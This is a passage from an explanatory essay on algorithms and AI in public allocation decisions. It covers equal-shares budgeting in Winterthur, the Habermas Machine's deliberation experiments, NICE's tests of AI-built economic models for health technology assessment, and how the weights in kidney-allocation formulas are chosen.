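The past data also include only projects that reached the ballot. If earlier committees always cut proposals for night shelters, the model has no votes on them to learn from. The researchers could not obtain the full lists of proposals, so they tested their method on shortlisted projects, and it may do worse on a full list.

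Shortlisting by people may be no better. Zambrano and colleagues describe the current process as obscure and poorly documented, often done by committees with no clear objective. A published algorithm would at least let residents see the selection criteria. The researchers suggest combining predicted votes with other aims, such as diversity, and having people review the result. That seems sensible, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give diversity relative to popularity, the same kind of choice as setting the weights in the repair fund.

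### The Method of Equal Shares

Most cities count participatory budgeting votes with what researchers call the greedy rule. It funds the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. This is easy to explain, but a majority that votes together can direct all the money to its own projects.

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a simple version in which residents vote yes or no on each project.

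1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, check whether its supporters have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. Among the projects they can afford, fund the one that costs its supporters least per head.
4. Charge the supporters equally. If someone has too little left, they pay what they have and the others cover the rest.
5. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

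When residents give points instead of yes-or-no votes, the rule looks for a price q per point that exactly covers the cost:

cost = sum over all voters of the smaller of (q × points given) and (money left)

It then funds the project with the lowest q.

Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 euros to spend on projects that cost 20,000 euros each. Sixty residents vote for all five northern projects, and the other forty vote for both southern ones. The greedy rule funds the projects with the most votes first, so the city spends the whole budget on the five northern projects.

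Under equal shares, each resident starts with 1,000 euros. A northern project costs its 60 supporters 333.33 euros each, while a southern one costs its 40 supporters 500 euros each, so the method funds the northern projects first.

| Project funded | Each supporter pays | Left per northern supporter | Left per southern supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Northern 1 | €333.33 | €666.67 | €1,000 |
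| Northern 2 | €333.33 | €333.33 | €1,000 |
| Northern 3 | €333.33 | €0 | €1,000 |
| Southern 1 | €500 | €0 | €500 |
| Southern 2 | €500 | €0 | €0 |

The city funds three northern and two southern projects. The fourth northern project has more votes than either southern one, but its supporters have already spent their shares. The rule doesn't consider where voters live, so forty cyclists or forty parents who voted alike would get the same protection.

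None of this is AI, because the rule is not trained on past elections and makes no predictions about voters. A resident with a spreadsheet can check the result if the city has also published how it breaks ties, such as which three of the five northern projects come first.

Choosing the rule is a human decision. If each resident counts one point for every funded project they backed, the greedy rule gives 300 points in total (60 people with five projects each) and equal shares gives 260. A council that wants the highest total has a reason to choose the greedy rule, while one that thinks it is wrong to fund nothing that forty per cent of residents backed has a reason to choose equal shares. The council can't settle this from the votes or the arithmetic, so it should choose the rule before anyone votes, when it doesn't yet know who will gain.

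Equal shares also has drawbacks. A group of 15 residents has only 15,000 euros and can't fund a 20,000-euro project alone. The method can leave money unspent too. If the split were 55 to 45, each side could afford two projects and 20,000 euros would remain, so the city would need another rule for spending it.

Shortlisting projects on predicted votes alone can also undo the protection that equal shares gives minorities. Suppose organisers cut the seven projects to the five with the most predicted votes, and the prediction is perfect. Only northern projects reach the ballot. Equal shares still funds three of them, but the southern residents have nothing to spend their 40,000 euros on.

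### The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur

Several cities in Poland and Switzerland have used equal shares. One of the best-documented cases is the Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, a group of residents chosen by lot who award about 400,000 Swiss francs a year to local cultural projects. The money comes from a private foundation, the Stiftung für Kunst, Kultur und Geschichte, not the city budget.

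In 2024 the committee had 37 members, who voted online on 56 shortlisted projects. At the final meeting they used a slider to see which projects equal shares would fund with different amounts of money. They chose to let the rule allocate half the budget, CHF 190,000, and to allocate the rest through discussion. They could also change the rule's list, but made only one small budget adjustment. Yang and Bachmann found that equal shares funded more projects than a greedy count of the same votes would have, and spread the money a little more evenly among voters.

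Software first grouped members who had voted alike for discussion, then mixed them. The mixed groups' choices followed the online votes more closely, and they more often resorted to voting with sticky notes. Of the 17 projects that Yang and Bachmann attribute to discussion, seven would have won on the online votes anyway, seven were chosen mainly because of the like-minded groups, and three mainly because of the mixed groups. The numbers are small, but putting everyone in mixed groups may not always be the best way to bring out less common preferences.

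The split process had two problems. The most popular projects won through the vote, so the group never discussed them. Some members were also unsure whether to choose what they liked or what would be good for the city.

The 2025 redesign, which Yang and Scheurer call Komitee Equal Shares, combined both kinds of judgement in one calculation. The members agreed on eight aims and weighted them by distributing points online. Curiosity and learning got 19 per cent, for example, and tradition and history got 6 per cent. The members also decided that half the budget should follow the aims and half individual votes. Of the CHF 380,000 budget, this gave curiosity and learning about CHF 36,000, tradition and history about CHF 11,000, and each member's votes roughly CHF 5,000.

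On decision day, small groups discussed how well the projects served particular aims and gave the projects points. Each member then distributed 20 points of their own. The algorithm treated each aim and each member as a voter with a budget to spend. It repeatedly funded the project with the strongest support among those whose backers could afford it, and divided the cost among those backers in proportion to their support. Yang and Scheurer accept that the aims' unequal budgets make it debatable whether the result still counts as proportional.

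The members funded 43 of 121 proposals. A greedy count would have funded 35 using individual votes alone, or 33 using group points alone, and the average grant would have been larger. Yang and Scheurer report that the funded projects scored a total of 86 for serving the committee's aims, against about 70 for each of the two greedy lists. The total is higher because the new rule funded more projects, and the average score per project is about the same on all three lists.

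Each member and each aim got a voting receipt listing where their money had gone. One cycling puppet theatre won CHF 14,893 with points from 17 individuals and several groups, and would have failed with points from only the individuals or only the groups. Such a receipt partly serves as a statement of reasons, since it shows a losing applicant who paid for the winners, but it doesn't explain why members preferred one play to another.

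Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their chance to take part. Several had not understood the algorithm, and one said it was "good to know that somehow everything was taken into account". Organisers had explained the results in a hurry at the end of the day. Trusting an algorithm without understanding it may be reasonable when others can check the calculation, but the members would have trusted a badly designed rule in much the same way. The survey is weak evidence about how refused applicants felt, since it asked only the people who made the awards.

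The algorithm also affected how people voted. Members saw the groups' points before casting their own, and some withheld points from projects that already looked likely to pass. If many people do this, a popular project can fail because its supporters expect others to vote for it. Hiding the group points until everyone has voted would prevent this, but members would lose information that some found helpful.

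### How the Habermas Machine drafted agreements

In the Kultur Komitee, people did the arguing and software only counted points. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, contributed to the discussion by drafting statements that a group might agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), published in *Science*, reports experiments from April and May 2023 that used versions of Chinchilla, an early DeepMind language model. The experiments are therefore now mainly of historical interest as a test of what AI can do, but their design is still a common point of reference.

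A group of up to five people answered a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other.

1. Each person wrote a short opinion with reasons.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person had written.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings to select statements to show the group.
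5. The participants ranked these statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner.
6. The system used the critiques to draft and select revised statements. The participants ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the system on participants' ratings to get as much approval from the group as possible. The second model was important to this. In later tests, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

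The study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Most were recruited online because they were easy to reach, but the researchers reproduced the main findings with a sample that matched the UK population. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. That lead is modest, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

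The results on dissent are mixed. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. Both did better than the LLM summaries that lost minority views in public consultations, probably because dissenters could criticise the draft. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, notes that support tended to rise more for majority positions. A minority could therefore get more space in the text while the group's opinion moved away from it.

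### Arguments and systems since 2024

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticizes the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because it can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. If three people slightly prefer draft A to draft B, and two find A unacceptable, A wins. The paper calls for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they most dislike. Its argument is much like the case for equal shares over the greedy rule. But the Habermas Machine applies its rule to predicted rankings before participants see any drafts, so they can't tell what they have missed.

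Other critics question the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that designing a discussion to produce consensus conflicts with Habermas's theory, which does not treat consensus as the purpose of deliberation. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the relationships between people that democratic participation depends on. The Habermas Machine's participants never met each other. Meeting matters more for budgets than for many other topics, because it helps northern and southern residents to have met if they have to share a budget every year.

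*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) is more favourable. It says that common ground can consist of claims people accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A useful statement might report where the group agrees and where it disagrees, leaving the disagreement to a vote or negotiation. This answers part of the complaint about consensus, but a system trained only for approval would need some changes to write such statements reliably.

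*Habermolt* (2026) takes the idea further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI can already combine thousands of opinions, and that the limit is now how much people are willing to read and write. That may be true of large consultations, but when residents decide a public budget, reading and arguing are part of how they learn what their neighbours need. In Winterthur, about half of those surveyed described some change of perspective. Residents may learn less if an AI representative does this work for them.

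### An experiment with people who lost the vote

In any vote over limited money, some people lose. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI and Collective Decisions* whether AI could help the losers accept the result without trying to make everyone agree. They asked 181 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform, to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers over foreign applicants.

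Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views. Some saw a visualisation that showed interviewed people as figures arranged by their predicted support for the proposal. Clicking on a figure opened a short biography and recordings from that person's interview, and these participants had to explore the profiles of three people with different views. The researchers randomly assigned about a quarter of the participants to both the interview and the visualisation, a quarter to neither, and the rest to only one.

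Everyone was then told that the decision had gone against them. The decision was simulated, and to make it convincing, the researchers chose which people appeared in the visualisation so that average support matched the announced result.

The visualisation raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, which are large effects for this kind of study. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. People also reported more respect for those who disagreed with them, but no more willingness to engage with them. The tool seems to have made losing easier to accept, though it did not measurably change people's support for the policies.

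The interview made people feel more heard but had little other effect, and combining it with the visualisation worked less well than might be expected. Among people who had been interviewed, the visualisation raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. If this holds elsewhere, a city that interviews residents at length and then rejects their project should not assume that the interview will make them feel better about the refusal.

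The comparison also favoured the visualisation, because people without it saw only the result. A list of written reasons might have worked nearly as well. The study did not include people who won, and participants had no actual repair or playground at stake.

The deception reveals a more serious problem with measuring success by trust. One participant suspected that the percentages were fake, then heard their own recording in the visualisation and decided that the process was genuine. The recordings were real, but the researchers had arranged the balance of opinion. A city could do the same, and its residents would probably trust the result too. High trust shows that people accepted a decision, but whether they were right to accept it depends on how accurate the count was and who can check it.

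Another participant complained that the announcement's only explanation was majority support and said, "That's not a reason." This complaint resembles the relevance condition in accountability for reasonableness. It is only partly right for a budget, because a majority is a good reason to fund a playground if the council promised to follow the vote. But majority support does not explain why that playground was worth the money.

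### Whether agreement gives authority to spend

Suppose five residents use a system like the Habermas Machine to discuss the repair fund and all endorse this statement: "The worst-damaged homes should come first, and the city should respect those who have waited longest." A critic could object that their endorsement doesn't give the council authority to spend money.

On the wording alone, the critic has a good case. The statement is compatible with a weight of 2 on waiting time, which ranks Quay Street above Mill Street, and with a weight of 1, which reverses the order, so the five residents have agreed on a sentence that doesn't settle their dispute. Training a system for approval could make this worse, since a statement with a specific number is easier to reject. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises a similar concern that aiming for endorsement in very large groups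 could produce short, bland statements.

Even a precise statement would bind nobody outside the group, because neither the other applicants nor the taxpayers who provide the money chose these five people to represent them. The Kultur Komitee could make awards because the foundation, which owned the money, had agreed beforehand to let the committee's members allocate it. Their authority didn't come from being chosen by lot or from agreeing with each other. A city council would likewise have to delegate the decision, within whatever limits the law sets.

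A statement endorsed by 50,000 residents may have a better democratic claim than a vote by a dozen councillors, depending on what the residents thought they were doing. If they knew that their endorsement would commit the money, everyone eligible could take part, and they could choose an alternative, then they have in effect held a referendum. Their authority comes from the ballot, and it would be the same if a clerk had drafted the text.

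Predicted support is weaker still. Fulay and colleagues' model matched people's stated positions 82 per cent of the time. That may be accurate enough for arranging figures on a screen, but in a close vote the errors could change the winner. Even a perfect prediction would leave residents without the chance to change their minds or refuse to take part. Zambrano and colleagues make a similar point about shortlisting, insisting that voters make the final decision.

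The objection therefore holds against treating a drafted statement as a decision, but the drafting is still useful. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* itself describes the output as a proposal for people to accept or reject. The council could take the five residents' statement, give waiting time a weight of either 1 or 2, and publish which homes it would repair under each weight. Residents would then have something specific to vote on, and the family on Mill Street could see what they would lose under one weight compared with the other.

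## Preparing evidence for committees that decide which treatments to fund

No health service can afford every treatment, so each must choose which to fund. Many countries have an agency that informs these decisions through health technology assessment (HTA), which means comparing what a treatment does for patients with what it costs. A committee then discusses the comparison and recommends whether the health service should pay for the treatment. In England the agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Most of what its committees see is text, data or a spreadsheet, so AI could do much of the preparation before they meet.

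### One appraisal from submission to recommendation

Agencies such as NICE measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less, so two years at half of full health also count as 1. The central figure in an appraisal is the extra cost of each extra QALY:

cost per QALY gained = (cost with new treatment − cost with current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

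Suppose a company has a new drug for a lung disease. Current treatment costs £26,000 over a patient's lifetime and gives 5.0 QALYs, while treatment with the new drug costs £50,000 and gives 5.6. The drug therefore costs £24,000 more for a gain of 0.6 QALYs, or £40,000 per QALY. The committee's usual limit is £30,000 per QALY.

NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), a position statement for organisations that submit evidence, lists possible uses of AI in much of this work without endorsing them.

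1. The company reviews the research. It searches for trials, screens several thousand abstracts and extracts the results. AI could help with all of this, though NICE considers data extraction less well established than screening.
2. The company builds an economic model, usually a spreadsheet, that projects lifetime costs and health from trials lasting a few years. An LLM could write the model's code or update it with new data.
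3. An external assessment group, usually a team of university researchers, looks for weaknesses in the submission. An LLM could run some of the checks.
4. Doctors and patient organisations describe the disease and its current treatment. An LLM could write a plain-language summary of the clinical evidence for them and for the committee's lay members.
5. The committee discusses the evidence and makes a draft recommendation. Others comment on the draft, and the committee may meet again.
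6. NICE publishes final guidance, after any appeal. If the committee has recommended the drug, the NHS in England normally has a legal duty to fund it.

The committee's discussion is the difficult part of the lung drug decision. The trial lasted two years, but the company assumes in its model that patients benefit for ten. If the benefit fades sooner and the gain is only 0.4 QALYs, the drug costs £60,000 per QALY. After hearing from a lung specialist, the committee settles on a gain of 0.5 QALYs. The company offers a discount that cuts the extra cost to £15,000, or £30,000 per QALY, and the committee recommends the drug.

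The figure of 0.5 is an estimate of an uncertain fact that nobody could have looked up. Choosing it also involves a value judgement about how much benefit of the doubt to give a new drug when paying for it takes money from other patients' care.

### How well AI has built and checked economic models

Economic modelling is the task for which NICE has published measured results. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes three tests that its HTA Innovation Laboratory arranged with two specialist companies, Estima Scientific and Value Analytics Labs. The tests used LLMs from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

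In one test, Estima's tool rebuilt a model that NICE had used for its guideline on medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Estima gave the tool a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs, and it produced about 1,500 lines of code, in which people found three errors. The tool's longest run took 24 minutes. The rebuilt model led to the same conclusion about cost-effectiveness as NICE's original, but its total costs and QALYs differed from the original's by 23 per cent when the tool used the LLM Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37 per cent with the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. With GPT-4o, the tool failed to run the model.

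Whether deviations of that size matter depends on where they fall. If the lung drug's model overstated every cost and every QALY by 23 per cent, for both treatments, the cost per QALY would not change. If its only error was to understate the QALYs with the new drug by 5 per cent, the gain would shrink from 0.6 to 0.32 and the cost per QALY would rise from £40,000 to £75,000. The gain is a small difference between two large totals, so a modest error in either total can change the funding decision.

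Estima attributed most of the deviation to differences in assumptions and little of it to coding errors. This makes the deviation harder to catch, because a reviewer could find no errors in the code and still miss that the tool had assumed a longer benefit than a human modeller would have. The tool did record its assumptions in a technical report, where a reviewer can check them.

In the second test, which was closer to a live appraisal, Value Analytics Labs used its tool to rebuild a published American model of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and then adapt it to the UK. The rebuilt model gave $360,000 per QALY, against $236,000 in the original. The company still judged it fit for purpose because the aim was to test adaptation. The UK results, £190,000 to £250,000, were higher than the figures in NICE's own appraisal of lecanemab, and NICE lacked the information to work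 out why. The tool was useful for finding UK data such as costs and death rates, but experts had to choose which parts of the model to change. The test gives stronger evidence that AI can save research time than that the adapted model was accurate.

The third test covered checking models. Economists do this partly by changing a model's inputs and seeing whether the outputs respond sensibly. For example, if they set the value of every state of health to zero, the QALYs should also fall to zero. Value Analytics Labs had an OpenAI model, o4-mini, judge an asthma model against NICE's 14-item checklist. o4-mini passed the asthma model on 12 items, as a human economist had. It failed the asthma model on a thirteenth because a person had set up the test incorrectly, and the asthma model passed once someone had corrected the setup. The last item did not apply.

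The human economist had found nothing wrong with the asthma model, so a tool that answered "pass" every time would have had the same seemingly perfect agreement with the economist. The set-up mistake is the only evidence from this test that the AI can notice a fault. Planting known errors in a model would test that ability much better.

None of the three tests measured how long people spent supervising the AI, so NICE can't yet say how much time the AI would save overall. The wider research is not much help either. NICE's accompanying review found 25 studies of generative AI in economic modelling, and over 90 per cent of them were conference abstracts by commercial authors.

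Literature screening needs a different kind of test, because an omitted trial leaves nothing in the submission to check. As with rare themes in consultations, high overall accuracy can hide omissions. A tool that misses two of 20 relevant trials can still sort 99.95 per cent of 4,000 abstracts correctly. If the drug didn't work in those two trials, the committee will get too favourable a picture of it. An agency should therefore measure the tool's recall, and have people search separately for relevant trials in a sample of reviews.

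### What NICE requires and recommends

In its position statement, NICE tells organisations to use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and to present simpler, more explainable methods first where those may be good enough. Organisations must declare that they used AI, explain why they chose it and report what people contributed. AI should add to human work and not replace it, with "a capable and informed human in the loop". The organisation stays accountable for everything it submits. NICE also asks for evidence of protection against tampering, including hidden instructions that could mislead an LLM. It considers AI use higher-risk when the aim is to estimate how much better one treatment is than another, and wants organisations to check such estimates with other methods.

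The 2025 report adds 19 advisory principles, which NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) sets out in more detail. While the methods are still new, NICE suggests that companies consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one, so that reviewers can compare them. It wants people to check the AI's work at critical stages, and developers to compare the AI's error rate with the usual human rate as well as with zero. By that standard, three errors in 1,500 lines is hard to judge without an error count for a similar model built by people.

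NICE also recommends audit logs that record changes to a model and any data sources the company considered and then dropped. These logs address a risk that grows as modelling gets faster. An economist may need months to build one model, but a company with an AI tool could build fifty in a week and submit the one most favourable to its drug. The submitted model might contain no errors, but the external assessment group could see from a log of the other 49 how the company had chosen it, provided that the company kept the log honestly.

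NICE's rules depend heavily on companies declaring their use of AI, and they may not be doing so. *Exploring the integration of artificial intelligence in health economic systematic review* covers 90 NICE appraisal reports from 28 May 2024 to 6 June 2025 and finds that none mentioned using AI for modelling, literature review or evidence synthesis. Some of those appraisals would have begun before NICE issued its position statement in August 2024. But *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE's AI plan for 2026/27, says the agency believes industry is already using AI for several health technology assessment tasks. If so, either the use began very recently or companies have not been reporting it.

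NICE has its own reasons to want AI to work, since it aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. It plans a framework of best practice for AI methods by March 2027 and hopes to test AI tools for literature reviews once it has approval on copyright. In the 2025 report, it proposed a mock appraisal that would use AI for either the company's submission or the external group's critique, while people did the other part in the usual way. NICE's *Health Technology Assessment Innovation Laboratory (HTA Lab)* now lists a test of an AI-assisted submission among its current projects.

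In *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment*, a paper for a November 2026 conference, Merchant, Yosef and colleagues at NICE summarise an exploratory project on what AI might do in HTA over five years. They drew on workshops, a review of AI governance and studies of AI in literature review. The people they consulted saw automation as a way to save time and favoured starting with low-risk tasks under human oversight. They also discussed AI agents that could coordinate all evidence gathering, and assessments that would update continuously as new research appeared. Continuous updates would create a governance problem, because a committee would need to know which version of the evidence it had discussed.

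Merchant and colleagues separate automation from what they call reasoning, where AI analyses evidence in ways that might support human judgement. An LLM could, for example, examine a submission as several invented characters, such as a doctor and a patient, to find points the company has missed. The researchers found this promising for preparing submissions, but not ready for routine use, and participants were more cautious about using it to assess evidence. Using an invented patient might well lead a company to measure tiredness. But real patients haven't agreed to be represented this way, and a committee would still need to find out from them whether they would accept more tiredness in return for fewer hospital visits.

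### Whether discussion is part of what makes a decision legitimate

If the committee's only purpose were to get accurate answers, a sufficiently accurate AI system would be a good reason to abolish it. Accuracy may be the only purpose of some of its work, such as predicting how long a drug's benefit will last. Committee members have no special skill at this, and a good model might do it better.

But the committee also decides how much doubt to tolerate and whether severe illness should count for more. People who lose out can reasonably want a hearing on these questions from someone they might have persuaded. Discussion then helps make a refusal legitimate, even if it doesn't change the decision. Accountability for reasonableness rests on similar thinking. In *NICE's use of cost effectiveness as an exemplar of a deliberative process*, Culyer tests 12 conjectures about the use of deliberation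 against NICE's procedures, and so treats NICE's use of cost-effectiveness as part of a discussion.

Discussion can also add information missing from the model. A patient might tell the committee that the current lung treatment requires a day in hospital every fortnight, and that she lost a job because of this. The company's model may have no way to account for this, but the committee can still ask whether it matters.

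The patients who lose out when the committee approves a treatment are absent from the decision. Suppose the lung drug costs the NHS an extra £30 million a year and produces 1,000 QALYs. If the NHS could have gained a QALY for every £15,000 it spent on other care, the same money would have produced 2,000. The patients who would have gained them might be waiting for a hip operation or a visit from a nurse, and they will never know that funding the lung drug affected their care. They have no company or charity to represent them and submit no evidence for an LLM to summarise. In *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, Lomas, Ochalek and Faria use NICE as their example to argue that the role of these opportunity costs is often unclear, even though the idea is basic to economics.

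This weakens the case for deliberation somewhat. A committee that hears from people who want the drug, but not from patients who would lose care to fund it, may be more generous than it should be. The absent patients' main protection is the limit on cost per QALY, which comes from a calculation. That limit doesn't protect them if it is too high, as £30,000 would be in this example. An agency could at least estimate the care other patients would lose and put that estimate on the first page of the committee's papers. AI might help to produce the estimate, but the committee would still have to decide how much weight to give people it can't identify.

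Opponents can add that committees are slow and inconsistent. While the lung committee waits for its second meeting, patients go without a drug that it will eventually recommend. Two committees with the same papers might also settle on different gains, such as 0.4 and 0.6 QALYs. At the discounted price, the first would get £37,500 per QALY and refuse, while the second would get £25,000 and accept. NICE's policies allow such differences because committees have to consider the needs of particular groups and the value of innovation as well as cost-effectiveness, and these can conflict. A fixed rule would be quicker and treat similar drugs alike.

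The complaint about inconsistency is strong, but a fixed rule would not remove the judgement about how long the benefit lasts. Someone would have to make that judgement when writing the rule or building the model, probably with fewer people watching. AI could help more directly by searching past appraisals for similar disputes. If earlier committees had usually refused to assume ten years of benefit from a two-year trial, this committee could still assume it, but would have to explain why. Much of the delay may come from preparing and correcting evidence, and an agency can try to shorten that work before it cuts the discussion.

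Most people in the field seem to want to keep committee discussions. In January 2025, 94 delegates from HTA agencies, health systems, companies and patient groups met at a policy forum in Portugal. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they agreed AI should not replace committee deliberation. They wanted oversight to match the risk, from spot checks for simple tasks to a ban on some uses.

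AI could still be used during live committee meetings, which NICE's 2025 principles suggest exploring to speed up decisions. Citeline's *AI Could Be Used 'In The Deliberation' Of HTA Reviews In England* quotes NICE's Pall Jonsson, one of Merchant's co-authors, as wanting to rethink HTA from scratch instead of only making the existing process faster. Using AI to look up a trial result during the meeting seems harmless, but using it to summarise what members have agreed so far is riskier, because tired members may accept its version. The discussion would then have less influence on the result than it appeared to.

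### Challenging evidence before the committee meets

Suppose the lung company's AI tool missed the two trials in which the drug didn't work, and a researcher elsewhere knows about them. She can comment on the draft recommendation, but by then the committee has spent a day discussing incomplete evidence and published a view. Members can still change their minds, but it would be easier for everyone if she could object before the meeting.

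Aziz, Sadique and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the London School of Economics propose a way to do this in *Pre-deliberative Contestability for AI in Health Technology Assessment*. They examined 29 sets of rules and guidelines on AI, health and health technology assessment (HTA), and checked whether each covered seven aspects of governance in a form that an agency could put into practice. None covered all seven. One aspect was contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision or the analysis behind it. The researchers found workable procedures for it in privacy law, rules for automated administration and HTA's rules for non-AI evidence. Guidance on AI in HTA mentioned contestability as a principle but gave no procedure for it.

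Their remedy is to let people challenge AI-derived evidence during the assessment, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher. They argue that contestability matters more than the other six aspects because it lets people outside the agency check whether the agency is meeting those six. For instance, a company can say that a human reviewed its literature search, but outsiders can test the claim only if they can see the search and object to it.

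A new route for challenges would partly duplicate the work of an agency's external assessment group, which will often find such mistakes. But the group has limited time and may not know of a small trial that a specialist or patient charity has followed for years. A more serious worry is that companies, which have the most money and expertise for making challenges, could use the route to delay an unfavourable critique, while a small charity might struggle to use it at all. Short deadlines and help for charities would reduce this problem. Challenges also conflict with commercial secrecy, since a useful one may require seeing a company's prompts or model.

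Aziz and colleagues call their framework preliminary, and nobody has tested it. Their review shows a gap in the written rules, but it does not show that AI evidence has misled a committee. The proposal needn't require a new process. HTA agencies that already have ways to challenge ordinary evidence could extend them to cover AI, and require companies to publish enough about their methods to make a challenge possible.

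### Which humans are in the loop

Promises of a "human in the loop" usually don't specify who that human should be. NICE says that reviewers should have expertise relevant to the stage they are checking, such as health economics, clinical knowledge, epidemiology or data science. These examples don't include personal experience of the disease. People who work on patient involvement in health technology assessment have asked whether human oversight will in practice mean oversight by experts, with patients brought in after the AI has selected and worded the evidence.

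The answer matters most for tasks that look safe. An agency that sorts uses of AI by risk, as the delegates in Portugal proposed, might well put summarising patients' evidence in the lowest group because it involves no calculation or recommendation. Suppose several lung patients write that they are afraid to go to sleep because they wake up unable to breathe, and the LLM summarises this as "disturbed sleep". An economist checking the summary would probably not notice the lost detail, but the patients would, and it might affect how much the committee thinks the drug is worth.

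The agency could therefore send the summary back to the patients' organisation before the meeting and ask what is missing. Before buying AI tools, it could also ask patients to help decide which uses are low-risk. But the patients who are easiest to find are those hoping to get the new drug, so adding them as reviewers does nothing for people waiting for hip operations. The agency also needs reviewers with no stake in the drug, whose job includes checking that the papers still include what other patients would lose if the drug were funded.

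## Ranking people for kidneys, housing and aid

Organ allocation ranks named people, so when a kidney goes to one patient, the records show who would have been next. Housing and emergency aid programmes often rank people too. By contrast, when NICE's committees decide which treatments a health service will fund, usually nobody can name the patients who lose out. A formula or model can produce a ranking, but somebody has to choose the criteria and deal with the cases that fit them badly.

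### How a kidney reaches a patient

In the United States, an organ procurement organisation finds recipients for a deceased donor's kidneys. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. Software ranks the compatible candidates on the national waiting list under published rules. The rules take account of blood type, immune compatibility, waiting time, expected survival after a transplant, and geography.
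2. The procurement organisation offers the kidney to the candidates' hospitals in that order.
3. Doctors at each hospital review the donor's details and can decline or express interest. Once their patient is next, they must formally accept or refuse. Hospitals can also set filters that decline some kidneys automatically.
4. After a refusal, the offer passes to the next candidate.

The formula therefore determines who is offered a kidney first, while clinicians judge whether the kidney suits their patient. A doctor may refuse a kidney for the patient at the top of the list in the hope that a healthier kidney will soon become available.

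The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system under federal oversight, sets the rules. Its committees draft changes and publish them for public comment, and then its board votes. For a planned points system called continuous distribution, the OPTN also invited people to compare pairs of considerations and say which should count for more. As in most public consultations, the answers came from people interested enough to volunteer. They help the OPTN choose the weights but don't determine them.

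### Choosing the weights

Suppose a much simpler formula scores patients from 0 to 1 on urgency (how soon they are likely to die without a transplant) and benefit (how many years a transplant would add). Patient A scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on benefit, while Patient B scores 0.5 on urgency and 0.9 on benefit.

| Weights | Patient A | Patient B | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency 0.7, benefit 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75 | 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62 | A |
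| Urgency 0.4, benefit 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 | 0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74 | B |

The ranking changes when the weight on urgency passes about 0.56. Prediction can't settle whether the weight should be above or below that value, just as it can't settle the weight on waiting time in the repair fund. The choice depends on whether a kidney should go to the person who will die soonest or to the one who will gain the most years of life.

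The scales also matter and are easier to overlook. Suppose a benefit score of 1 stands for 20 extra years, so A would gain 8 years and B would gain 18. If the designers let 1 stand for 40 years instead, A and B score 0.2 and 0.45 on benefit. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A now gets 0.48 and B gets 0.47, so A goes first although the weights have not changed. If the OPTN asked the public only about weights, a technical choice of scale could cancel the effect of the public's answer.

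### Kidneys that leave the sequence

Even a formula that everyone accepts can waste kidneys, because they deteriorate while they are being offered to people in order. According to Pollack and colleagues, nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted, and many of these were probably usable. If a procurement organisation expects the sequence to take too long, it can make an out-of-sequence offer, which bypasses people higher on the list to place the kidney quickly. This may save the kidney, but it is unfair to anyone bypassed who would have accepted it. Other researchers have found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of sequence.

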